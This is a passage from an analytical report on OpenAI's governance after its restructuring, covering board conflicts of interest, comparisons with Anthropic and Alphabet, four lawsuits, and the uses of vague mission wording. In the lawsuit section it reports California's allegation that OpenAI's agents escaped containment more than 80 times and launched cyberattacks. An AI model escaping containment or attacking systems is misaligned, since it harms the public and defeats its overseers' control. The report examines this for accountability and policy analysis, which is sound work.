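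The *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move, but a company looking for good publicity could have chosen someone more agreeable. On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Giving a well-known critic access to the company's safety decisions hurts OpenAI if it means to ignore them.

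Directors' business ties are a separate problem. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors on the board before Christiano joined had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers, and Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

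A customer wants good models early and cheaply, while an investor in data centers wants OpenAI to spend heavily. Neither has much to gain from a long delay for safety.

According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, from which OpenAI has discussed buying power. About two months after the restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares. A US House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

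For example, suppose a director owns 10% of a supplier and 0.1% of the AI company that buys from it. If the AI company overpays by $1 billion, the director's stake in the supplier gains up to $100 million in value and their stake in the AI company loses $1 million.

A conflict of interest alone is not a breach. Under Delaware law, a company can defend a contract that involves one by showing that directors without a stake approved it after full disclosure, or that its terms were fair. To judge the Cerebras contract, outsiders would need to know who voted on it, who recused themselves, and what prices other suppliers had offered. OpenAI's board decides which of its directors count as independent, and it could help its case by publishing its reasons for those decisions.

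Critics argued in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives raise serious questions about whether Microsoft hand-picked the board. Only the Foundation is supposed to choose the company's directors, so proof that an investor was still choosing them would be strong evidence of a breach.

### How the grades have changed

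Christiano's appointment settled one of the two undecided grades in OpenAI's favor. The other concerns the annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October. OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December, though it could argue that "annually" means by the end of the year.

The grade for considering only the mission in safety decisions has become harder to defend. In its November complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleged that OpenAI had ignored its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. The state sued the Foundation as well as the company. It also accused OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the stonewalling allegation is true, there is also less reason to presume that officials learn much from OpenAI's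 regular meetings with the attorney general's office.

OpenAI made its general defense in October 2025, before the grades, when Taylor wrote that the restructuring kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that, since the attack, the company has also asked California's governor for a stronger safety law with independent audits. This counts in OpenAI's favor, because an audit could replace many of the presumptions with evidence.

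### Anthropic and Alphabet

Taylor's claim is reasonable on paper, as a comparison with OpenAI's two main rivals shows.

| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | A trust elects a majority; the founders have the largest say over the rest | Shareholders, with about half the votes belonging to two founders |
| What directors must consider | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise mission and profit | Public benefit, profit and the people affected | Shareholders' interests |
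| Who can enforce the public purpose | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit; shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody, because its certificate has no such purpose |

Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that two shares largely determine who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one, which never expires and lets it elect a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders owns the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that voting power, which ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

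Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no power over it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, but the buyers can't decide a vote even if they all agree. This protects the mission from investors, but it also means hardly anyone can vote out the founders and trustees if they abandon the mission.

The trust has not always had a majority on the board in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer using the name loops, describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust elects directors to four of the seven seats, but one of those seats had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and Anthropic's chief executive breaks ties. Until the trustees filled the seat, the chief executive's side could win any vote that split along those lines.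 The agreement that governs the trust was also not public, so outsiders could not tell how it might end or what might bind the trustees.

Another weakness is that the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

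Alphabet's case is simpler because it promised so little, and Google DeepMind's mission does not bind any director. According to press reports in 2021, the laboratory had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks. Alphabet deserves no credit for its clean record on this reading, because it has no special procedure to violate.

### Do all three follow the money?

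In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies AI in the public interest, published Lévesque's comparison of the three companies. She found that they all resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

Because the claim uses the word "any," one clear exception is enough to refute it. The best candidate is Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to lift its limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in August that the government's blacklisting of the company was unlawful. Anthropic could not have counted on winning, though.

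A defender of the finding could reply that the refusal was good for business, since it may have attracted customers and staff. But if every sacrifice counts as an investment, no conduct could contradict the finding. A fair test would use what Anthropic's executives expected when they decided. The refusal is an exception if their forecasts in February showed a large loss with no likely gain, but it is consistent with the finding if they expected to profit from it.

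Good evidence supports Lévesque's side too. OpenAI removed its profit caps when investors objected to them, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone when rivals would not. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The public record is incomplete in a way that favors her, because a company has little reason to announce that its committee stopped a lucrative plan. Kolter's two delays became widely known because a lawyer asked him about them in court.

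Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report, stated the finding more modestly, saying that structure "alone does not force" companies to live up to their missions. February's events fit this version. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government moved to end Anthropic's contracts, although a charity chooses OpenAI's directors and no charity controls Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement had similar limits, which weakens the contrast, but Anthropic still took the larger risk despite having the less protective structure. Three companies are too few to show that structure makes no difference.

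Lévesque also expects public share sales to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, while giving activists new ways to intervene. One is to sue over how a PBC's directors balance profit and public benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted PBC can do this only if together they own at least 2% of the company, which would be $30 billion of stock at Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion. Once the shares trade on an exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, that is about 22,500 shares, which a charity or a rich individual could buy.

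### Going through the motions

One objection to the procedural reading is that a company can follow every step and still do what it had already planned. Airport security shows how a procedure can be carried out without achieving its purpose. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screening was in operation.

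OpenAI's history supports the objection. The nonprofit's board acted within its powers both when it fired Altman in 2023 and when it took him back. But the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes his return to Microsoft and to employees the company could not replace.

A sham process does not satisfy the procedural reading, because the second condition concerns people's actual reasons. The board acted properly if it took Altman back because it believed the mission would suffer without him and his staff, but it broke the rule if its members gave in to an investor, even if the minutes record a different reason.

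Courts have also looked beyond formal compliance. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company had passed inspections and had managers responsible for food safety. But according to a shareholder's lawsuit, the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety, even though ice cream was the company's only product. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. By that standard, an AI developer's safety committee needs a dependable way to learn about escaped agents.

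This only partly answers the objection. Honest and diligent members can still have no influence if managers consult them only after a decision is settled. An auditor could check for this by comparing each release plan before and after the committee saw it. The auditor could also copy the airport testers by giving the committee a safety report with a serious omission and seeing whether anyone notices.

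A harder test may already be under way. In November, Christiano called for a temporary halt to work on better training algorithms because thieves could too easily steal the results (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought AI companies would need months, possibly up to a year, to fix their security. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. But his proposal looks like a security issue, on which OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission. If the SSC debates the proposal and rejects it in writing on safety grounds, the procedure will have worked, even if Christiano turns out to be right. If OpenAI carries on without putting the question to the committee, it will be hard to see what purpose the committee serves.

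## What happened when breach was alleged in court

In four major lawsuits since 2024, plaintiffs have accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose or of deceiving or endangering the public. No court in these cases has yet had to decide what it means to benefit humanity. A judge dismissed one suit because the plaintiff sued too late, and the plaintiffs in the other three base their claims mostly on specific statements and dangers.

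### Whether a donor could sue

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In February 2024, when he owned a rival company, xAI, he sued in state court, alleging that OpenAI had broken a "founding agreement" to develop AGI for humanity's benefit as an open-source nonprofit. He withdrew that suit the day before a hearing and filed another in federal court in August. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims, of which the judge had dismissed more than a dozen, including breach of an express contract. Musk then dropped his implied-contract claim. The jury considered two claims against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense.

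A plaintiff needs standing, a stake in the dispute that the law recognizes. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest". It excluded the general public to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

Musk claimed a special interest as a donor. OpenAI answered that he had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The funds owned the money and could legally have ignored his advice. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a contract has no more control over a nonprofit's conversion than parents have over a grown child's career.

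In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she explained that Musk had standing because the funds had made the gifts he recommended. She reasoned that the opposite rule would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce. The ruling helps donors, but it does not help the people a charity exists to serve.

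### Two terms more definite than the mission

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a giver who intends to create a trust. OpenAI argued that Musk's money was a gift for its general purposes, which creates no trust. That argument would have been stronger if Musk had relied on the mission alone, because a gift to benefit humanity is hard to distinguish from a gift for whatever OpenAI does.

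Musk testified that he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI denied ever promising to stay a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides for a trial. She noted that a gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital does research anyway. A jury could look for a breach of terms like Musk's by asking whether OpenAI had published its technology and was still a nonprofit, without having to decide whether anyone was better off.

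The case also produced unusually direct evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders were sincere. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if OpenAI converted within three months, "it was a lie".

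In California, a promise made with no intention of keeping it can be fraud. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Brockman's notes could be read as showing an intent to deceive. They could also show that he was trying to avoid making a promise he might not keep. By January 2018 he was telling Musk only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. To decide between these readings, a jury would have had to compare the dates of the notes with exactly what Musk heard, and it never reached that question.

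### A verdict about dates

Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024. The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment, so the trust claim was too late if he had discovered the alleged breach, or should have, before August 2021. He said he learned the truth only when OpenAI announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. But Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement of it in 2019. Musk also testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled".

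The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On May 18, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims were filed too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The clerk interrupted an expert's testimony to announce the verdict, an hour into his explanation of how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

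The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She immediately accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach. She did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken the trust's terms, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. She also did not have to rule on the remedies Musk sought, which Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, described as $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to the for-profit structure.

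OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit "technical". Savitt is partly right, because jurors who found Musk's claims late must have rejected Musk's account of when he learned the facts. But the verdict does not clear OpenAI of the alleged breach, because a claim filed too late can still be true.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers had also refused to let lawyers respond to jurors' questions about AI safety. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

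Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. An advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the appeal would concern the judge's own decision. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when someone should have discovered something. Even if Musk won, he would probably get only another chance to argue that OpenAI broke its promises.

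His defeat shows why it is hard to sue over a pledge that a company erodes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took Microsoft's largest investment in 2023 and removed its profit caps in 2025. If someone sues after an early step, a court may find that the company can still keep its promise, as happened to Taylor with his mares, but if they wait until the whole change is obvious, it may find that the early steps happened too long ago.

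The suit made useful facts public. An OpenAI representative testified that investors and employees had to receive "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit got the remaining profits. If their capped claims were exactly $250 billion, the old profit-sharing rule would have given the nonprofit more than its 26% stake once the company was worth over about $338 billion ($250 billion ÷ 0.74). OpenAI was worth about $852 billion at the time of the trial. The real threshold was probably higher, because $250 billion was a minimum and may leave out later investors' caps.

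### California's suit over dangerous testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue OpenAI without having donated to it. On November 16, 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He sued under a law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a law against public nuisances. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a town's river.

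California Attorney General Bonta supervises the Foundation as a charity, but neither law he is suing under depends on its charitable purpose. In the complaint's introduction, he contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with what its agents did. He does not mention OpenAI's mission or the October 2025 restructuring agreement there. The state can win by proving that those assurances were likely to mislead people, or that the testing unreasonably endangered the public.

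According to California, OpenAI has described only some of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to, so outsiders cannot tell how serious most of them were. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) summarized the allegation as agents escaping containment more than 80 times and launching cyberattacks. But an agent can escape without attacking anyone, so there may have been fewer attacks than losses of control.

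Public officials have an advantage over private plaintiffs because they can demand documents without first suing. Bonta did so in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Musk could not compel OpenAI to hand over Brockman's notes until his claims had survived the company's first attempt to have them dismissed.

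The state wants civil penalties, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and an order to end the alleged nuisance. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about two minutes at $50 billion a year. The court could impose far more if it instead counted each person who received a misleading assurance. An injunction would probably matter more than penalties, because the court could use it to dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

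OpenAI's public objection that California singled it out does not address the nuisance claim. A better defense might be that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public. California courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct. This resembles asking whether OpenAI does more good than harm, but it covers only the company's testing, not everything it does.

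### Florida's use of the mission as advertising

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted.

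The pledge has a larger role in Florida's suit than in California's. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General quotes OpenAI's 2015 aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", then describes how the company took on investors. The state also presents the current mission, and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", as part of a marketing campaign by the company. It cites the mission again in arguing that a Florida court has jurisdiction over the Foundation, which it says is responsible for setting OpenAI's safety mission.

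Florida has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT or sold them an unsafe product, not that it failed to benefit humanity. Its complaint therefore pairs the mission with more specific advertising, such as assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and offers evidence against those claims. Some of this evidence is imprecise. For example, the complaint cites a study that found errors in about 45% of answers about world events, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots. Those claims are still easier to test than the mission. Courts also tend to treat broad praise of a company or product as exaggeration that nobody relies on, which gives Florida another reason not to depend on the mission.

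Specific violations are also easier to count. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and says ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such users, the penalty could reach $200 million. Nobody could make a similar calculation for a failure to benefit all of humanity.

### Warnings as evidence

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

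Those warnings are more useful than the pledges for showing that a company could have foreseen the harm. Once an executive has said AI might cause a catastrophe, the company can hardly argue that nobody saw the danger coming, whereas a pledge mainly shows what the company hoped to achieve. But open warnings make deception harder to prove, since a company that publicly describes a risk is not hiding it. They better support an argument that it is unfair to expose the public to a danger the developers themselves recognize.

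The nonprofits will also have to prove standing. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has allowed private plaintiffs to sue only if they lost money or property because of the conduct. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. Public Citizen could therefore cite the hours its staff spent responding to frontier AI, but it would have to separate them from time spent preparing the lawsuit.

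Of the four suits, this one comes closest to the trial Gonzalez Rogers imagined. California's appeals courts disagree on how to decide whether a practice is unfair, but some weigh its usefulness against the harm it causes. If the judge takes that approach, the developers could cite medical research and cheaper services, and the nonprofits could cite the risk of catastrophe. The judge would then have to compare benefits and harms to the public, but would still not decide what any developer had promised.

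### Why plaintiffs seldom rely on the pledge

| Suit | Why the plaintiff may sue | What the plaintiff must mainly prove | Role of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | He donated | OpenAI broke terms attached to his gifts | Background to two narrower terms |
| California | Its attorney general enforces state law | Misleading assurances or dangerous testing | Absent from the complaint's introduction |
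| Florida | Its attorney general enforces state law | Misleading claims or an unsafe product | Quoted as marketing |
| Public Citizen and others | Possibly the staff time they diverted | Unfair business practices | Less important than leaders' warnings |

Lawsuits by users and their families follow the same pattern. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes allegations that OpenAI released the model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. The legal claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide, which require the plaintiffs to prove what the product did to particular people.

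The main exception is Musk's original "founding agreement", which included the promise to develop AGI for humanity's benefit. But the judge dismissed his claim of an express contract, he dropped his claim of an implied one, and he went to trial on narrower terms. His case suggests that the pattern partly reflects which claims survive in court, not just what plaintiffs care about.

Standing explains much of it. Private plaintiffs need a donation, an injury or some other loss of their own, so they build their cases around that loss. Florida's attorney general represents Florida's public, not the worldwide beneficiaries of a Delaware charity. But standing cannot explain California's choice, because Bonta has authority to enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose.

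Time limits do not explain his choice either. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so a claim over the October 2025 restructuring could remain open until 2035. Time limits matter more to private plaintiffs such as Musk.

The best explanation for California's suit is that it is easier to prove than a claim that the Foundation betrayed its mission. The state can compare OpenAI's assurances about monitoring with its records from June and July 2026. To prove a betrayal, the state would first have to persuade a court to adopt one interpretation of the mission. It is also much easier for a court to order a company to monitor its tests than to order it to benefit everyone.

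Bonta may have another reason to avoid arguing about the mission, since he had agreed not to object to the restructuring. If he claimed that the new structure betrays the charity, he would face questions about why he accepted it. There is no public evidence that this influenced him, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him a strong case without that claim.

The absence of a judgment against OpenAI is weak evidence that the company has kept its pledge, because most people cannot sue over the pledge and those who can have found easier claims. If an attorney general sued the Foundation's directors for betraying the mission, the court might avoid defining "benefit" and instead use the directors' emails and minutes to decide whether they had put investors' interests ahead of the mission.

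## How vague wording helps and hurts the developer

Most plaintiffs who sued OpenAI relied on narrower claims than a breach of its mission because those claims were easier to prove. Vague wording therefore gives a developer some protection in court. It also has legitimate uses, and it can hurt the developer.

### Vague, ambiguous and general

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, but no exact height separates them. A word is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, as "bank" does. A statement is general if it leaves out details. "She has a pet" is clear, but it leaves out what kind of animal she has.

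OpenAI's pledge is loose in three ways. "Benefits" is vague, because nobody can say exactly how small an improvement is too small to count. "All of humanity" is ambiguous, since it can mean each person or the species as a whole. The pledge is also general, because it gives no date, amount or method. In March 2026 Taylor called the mission "a multi-faceted endeavor", and he had earlier written that both the business and the nonprofit would advance it. If selling a product and giving money away both count, OpenAI can present almost anything it does as work on the mission.

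OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, and it could make the sentence less general by adding details. It would have to set a threshold to remove the vagueness, and any threshold is partly arbitrary. A minimum income of $3 a day is no more correct than one of $3.10, but outsiders can check whether people have reached it.

### How loose wording can pay

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that organizations often benefit from stating their goals ambiguously, because people who disagree can then support the same goal. One OpenAI employee may think the mission is mainly to prevent a catastrophe, while another thinks it is to get ChatGPT to more people, and they can work together without settling the matter. Eisenberg added that an organization with ambiguous goals can change course more easily and can deny having meant what a critic says it meant. His argument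 was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often ambiguity helps.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a mathematical model of vague statements in 1982. In their model of "cheap talk", someone who knows a fact sends a message to someone who must act on it. The message is free to send and can't be checked, and the two people want slightly different things.

Suppose a regulator wants to match a new model's freedom to its safety, with both measured from 0 to 1. Only the developer knows the model's safety score, every score is equally likely, and the developer always wants the model to have 0.1 more freedom than its score justifies. If the regulator believed exact scores, a developer whose model scored 0.4 would report 0.5. The regulator knows this, so it ignores exact scores.

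The developer can credibly communicate only whether its model's score is below or above 0.3. The regulator responds with the average of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model scores exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. With a lower score it prefers 0.15, and with a higher one it prefers 0.65, so it never has a reason to lie.

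If the developer wants *b* more freedom than the score justifies, the number of different messages it can credibly send is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. It can send two messages when *b* is 0.1 and seven when *b* is 0.01. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from what the developer says.

In this model, the developer does not gain from being vague. Both sides would do better on average if the regulator could trust exact scores. Vague statements can therefore result from distrust, and outside inspection would make precise ones believable. But the model concerns facts the developer already knows, while a pledge is about the future.

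Experiments with voters test more directly whether vagueness puts people off. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Tomz and Van Houweling surveyed 1,001 American adults about government services. Respondents chose between a candidate with an exact position, such as a medium increase, and one who gave only a range, such as an increase of unstated size. Half saw candidates labeled with letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

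Averaged across all the matchups, respondents chose the vague candidate 50% of the time, whether the candidates were labeled with letters or parties. Vagueness seemed to help most when the respondent's own view was midway between the two candidates. In those cases, 64% chose the vague candidate when the labels were letters and 62% when they were parties. Respondents also assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their views, but did not assume that a vague opponent was far from them. If people treat companies the same way, someone who already admires OpenAI will interpret its pledge favorably, but someone who dislikes it won't necessarily interpret it with hostility.

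Another comparison in the same experiment more closely resembles the choice between a vague pledge and a precise version of it. The exact candidate's position was in the middle of the vague candidate's range. Only 32% chose the vague candidate when the candidates were labeled with letters, but 50% did when they had party labels. The researchers suspected that the first comparison drew unusual attention to the vagueness. Still, a developer might lose support if a rival made the same promise precisely. No developer has had to worry about that, because the leading companies' stated aspirations are remarkably similar, as Lévesque notes.

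Ambiguity can also fail to win support. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas tested the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the 2020 presidential campaign. The ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents.

Lawyers use vague terms even when billions of dollars are at stake. A company that agrees to buy another can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change", which the contract seldom defines in numbers. Pfizer's agreement to buy Wyeth set a $4.5 billion termination fee and even limited the salaries of Wyeth's new employees, but left this term vague (Choi and Triantis, 2010, *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*).

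Parties may choose vague wording because precise wording takes time to negotiate, or because the side asking for precision may seem to expect a fight. Choi and Triantis add that vague wording makes lawsuits more expensive, which can discourage false claims. Suppose a buyer withdraws from a deal to buy a company, and the seller could sue for $100 million at a cost of $40 million. If nothing serious has happened to the company, the seller has a 70% chance of winning and expects to gain $30 million by suing. If something serious has happened, its chance is 20% and it expects to lose $20 million. The seller therefore sues only when the buyer had no good reason to withdraw. A precise trigger, such as a 15% fall in the share price, would be cheaper to apply but would let the buyer escape after a harmless dip.

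*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) defends leaving some details of a contract for a court to settle later. The economists quoted in Improbable Research's *‘Optimally Vague’ contracts and their benefits to society* (2018) say that everyone gains when courts interpret vague clauses, because their rulings set precedents that make later contracts more complete.

These advantages depend on someone who can sue and a court that will rule. OpenAI's public pledge rarely meets either condition, so courts have set no precedents on its vague wording. They could set some if an attorney general enforced the rule that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

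### Claiming a lot and defending a little

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared a dishonest way of arguing to a type of medieval castle. A speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when somebody objects, and returns to the bold one after the critic has gone. The bold claim is like the castle's bailey, a courtyard that was pleasant to live in but hard to defend. The modest claim is like its motte, a mound with a tower where people could retreat from attackers.

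A developer could use Shackel's maneuver by advertising that AI will make everyone better off, telling critics that it only meant AI would do more good than harm, and then running the advertisement again. Altman makes both kinds of claim in his April 2026 principles. He wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", but ends by committing OpenAI only to "doing our part to make the future better than the past". This isn't Shackel's maneuver, because Altman published the two claims together, for the same readers, and no critic had forced him to retreat. Publishing them together is more candid than holding back the modest claim until critics object.

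OpenAI came closer at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, when it announced "the AGI era" but its president called AGI a "spiritual concept". Even then, he did not withdraw his view that OpenAI had reached AGI.

A company can also make a strong commitment and offer evidence for a weaker one. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda moves from benefiting all of humanity to making its technology "freely and safely accessible". As evidence, OpenAI reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, and says this mirrors the global workforce. But only a small share of the world's workers earn more than $100,000, so a company could make the same claim even if its users were far richer than humanity as a whole.

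To show that OpenAI switches between claims in Shackel's sense, critics would need dated statements that show the switch. For example, its lawyers might tell a court that the mission is only an aspiration, and its next advertising campaign might present the mission as a guarantee. No clear example has emerged.

### What OpenAI removed from its mission

American charities describe their missions in a yearly tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 and noted that the tax authority can use such descriptions to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption.

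| Tax year | Change in wording | Effect on what outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help build safe AI; spread benefits "widely and evenly"; share plans and capabilities openly | Outsiders could check what OpenAI published, what it owed investors and who gained |
| 2018 | Removed the wish to share plans and capabilities openly | Lost the easiest test |
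| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" | Little effect |
| 2021 | Replaced "most likely to benefit" with "benefits", and helping the world build safe AI with developing it responsibly | Made OpenAI more directly responsible |
| 2022 | Added "safely" | Made safety part of the main aim |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, which is about benefiting "all of humanity" | Lost safety, freedom from financial return and even distribution, but widened the scope |

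Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return. The word appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mentioned safe AI in some form.

The timing looks bad for OpenAI. Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. By then OpenAI had removed its profit caps to satisfy investors, so it could hardly have kept describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Deleting those words was at least honest, but it also meant that OpenAI could no longer be held to a standard it would have failed.

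The deletion of "safely" is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 uses a one-sentence mission that had been in the Charter since 2018, alongside a separate commitment to long-term safety. The same return also refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a passage about creating the Safety and Security Committee.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words changed "to serve the same goal", which is true only if the goal is very general. A company that made the world richer but sent nearly all the gains to its shareholders could perhaps claim to have met the 2024 wording, but it would plainly have failed to spread the benefits "evenly".

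Alnoor Ebrahim, the management professor who drew attention to the deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission, argued in an article republished by The Fletcher School that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when their mission does not mention it. The safety committee's power to halt a release partly answers him. But the deletion also matters more since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain emphasizes that the company's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. A director could argue that releasing a model early benefits humanity more than another month of testing. That would be harder to argue if the mission still included "safely".

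In *Our structure*, OpenAI says it was founded in 2015, then gives its present mission sentence and writes that this mission "continues to guide everything we do". A reader could easily conclude that the wording dates from 2015, but in that year's certificate OpenAI wrote of benefiting "the public" and of open-source technology.

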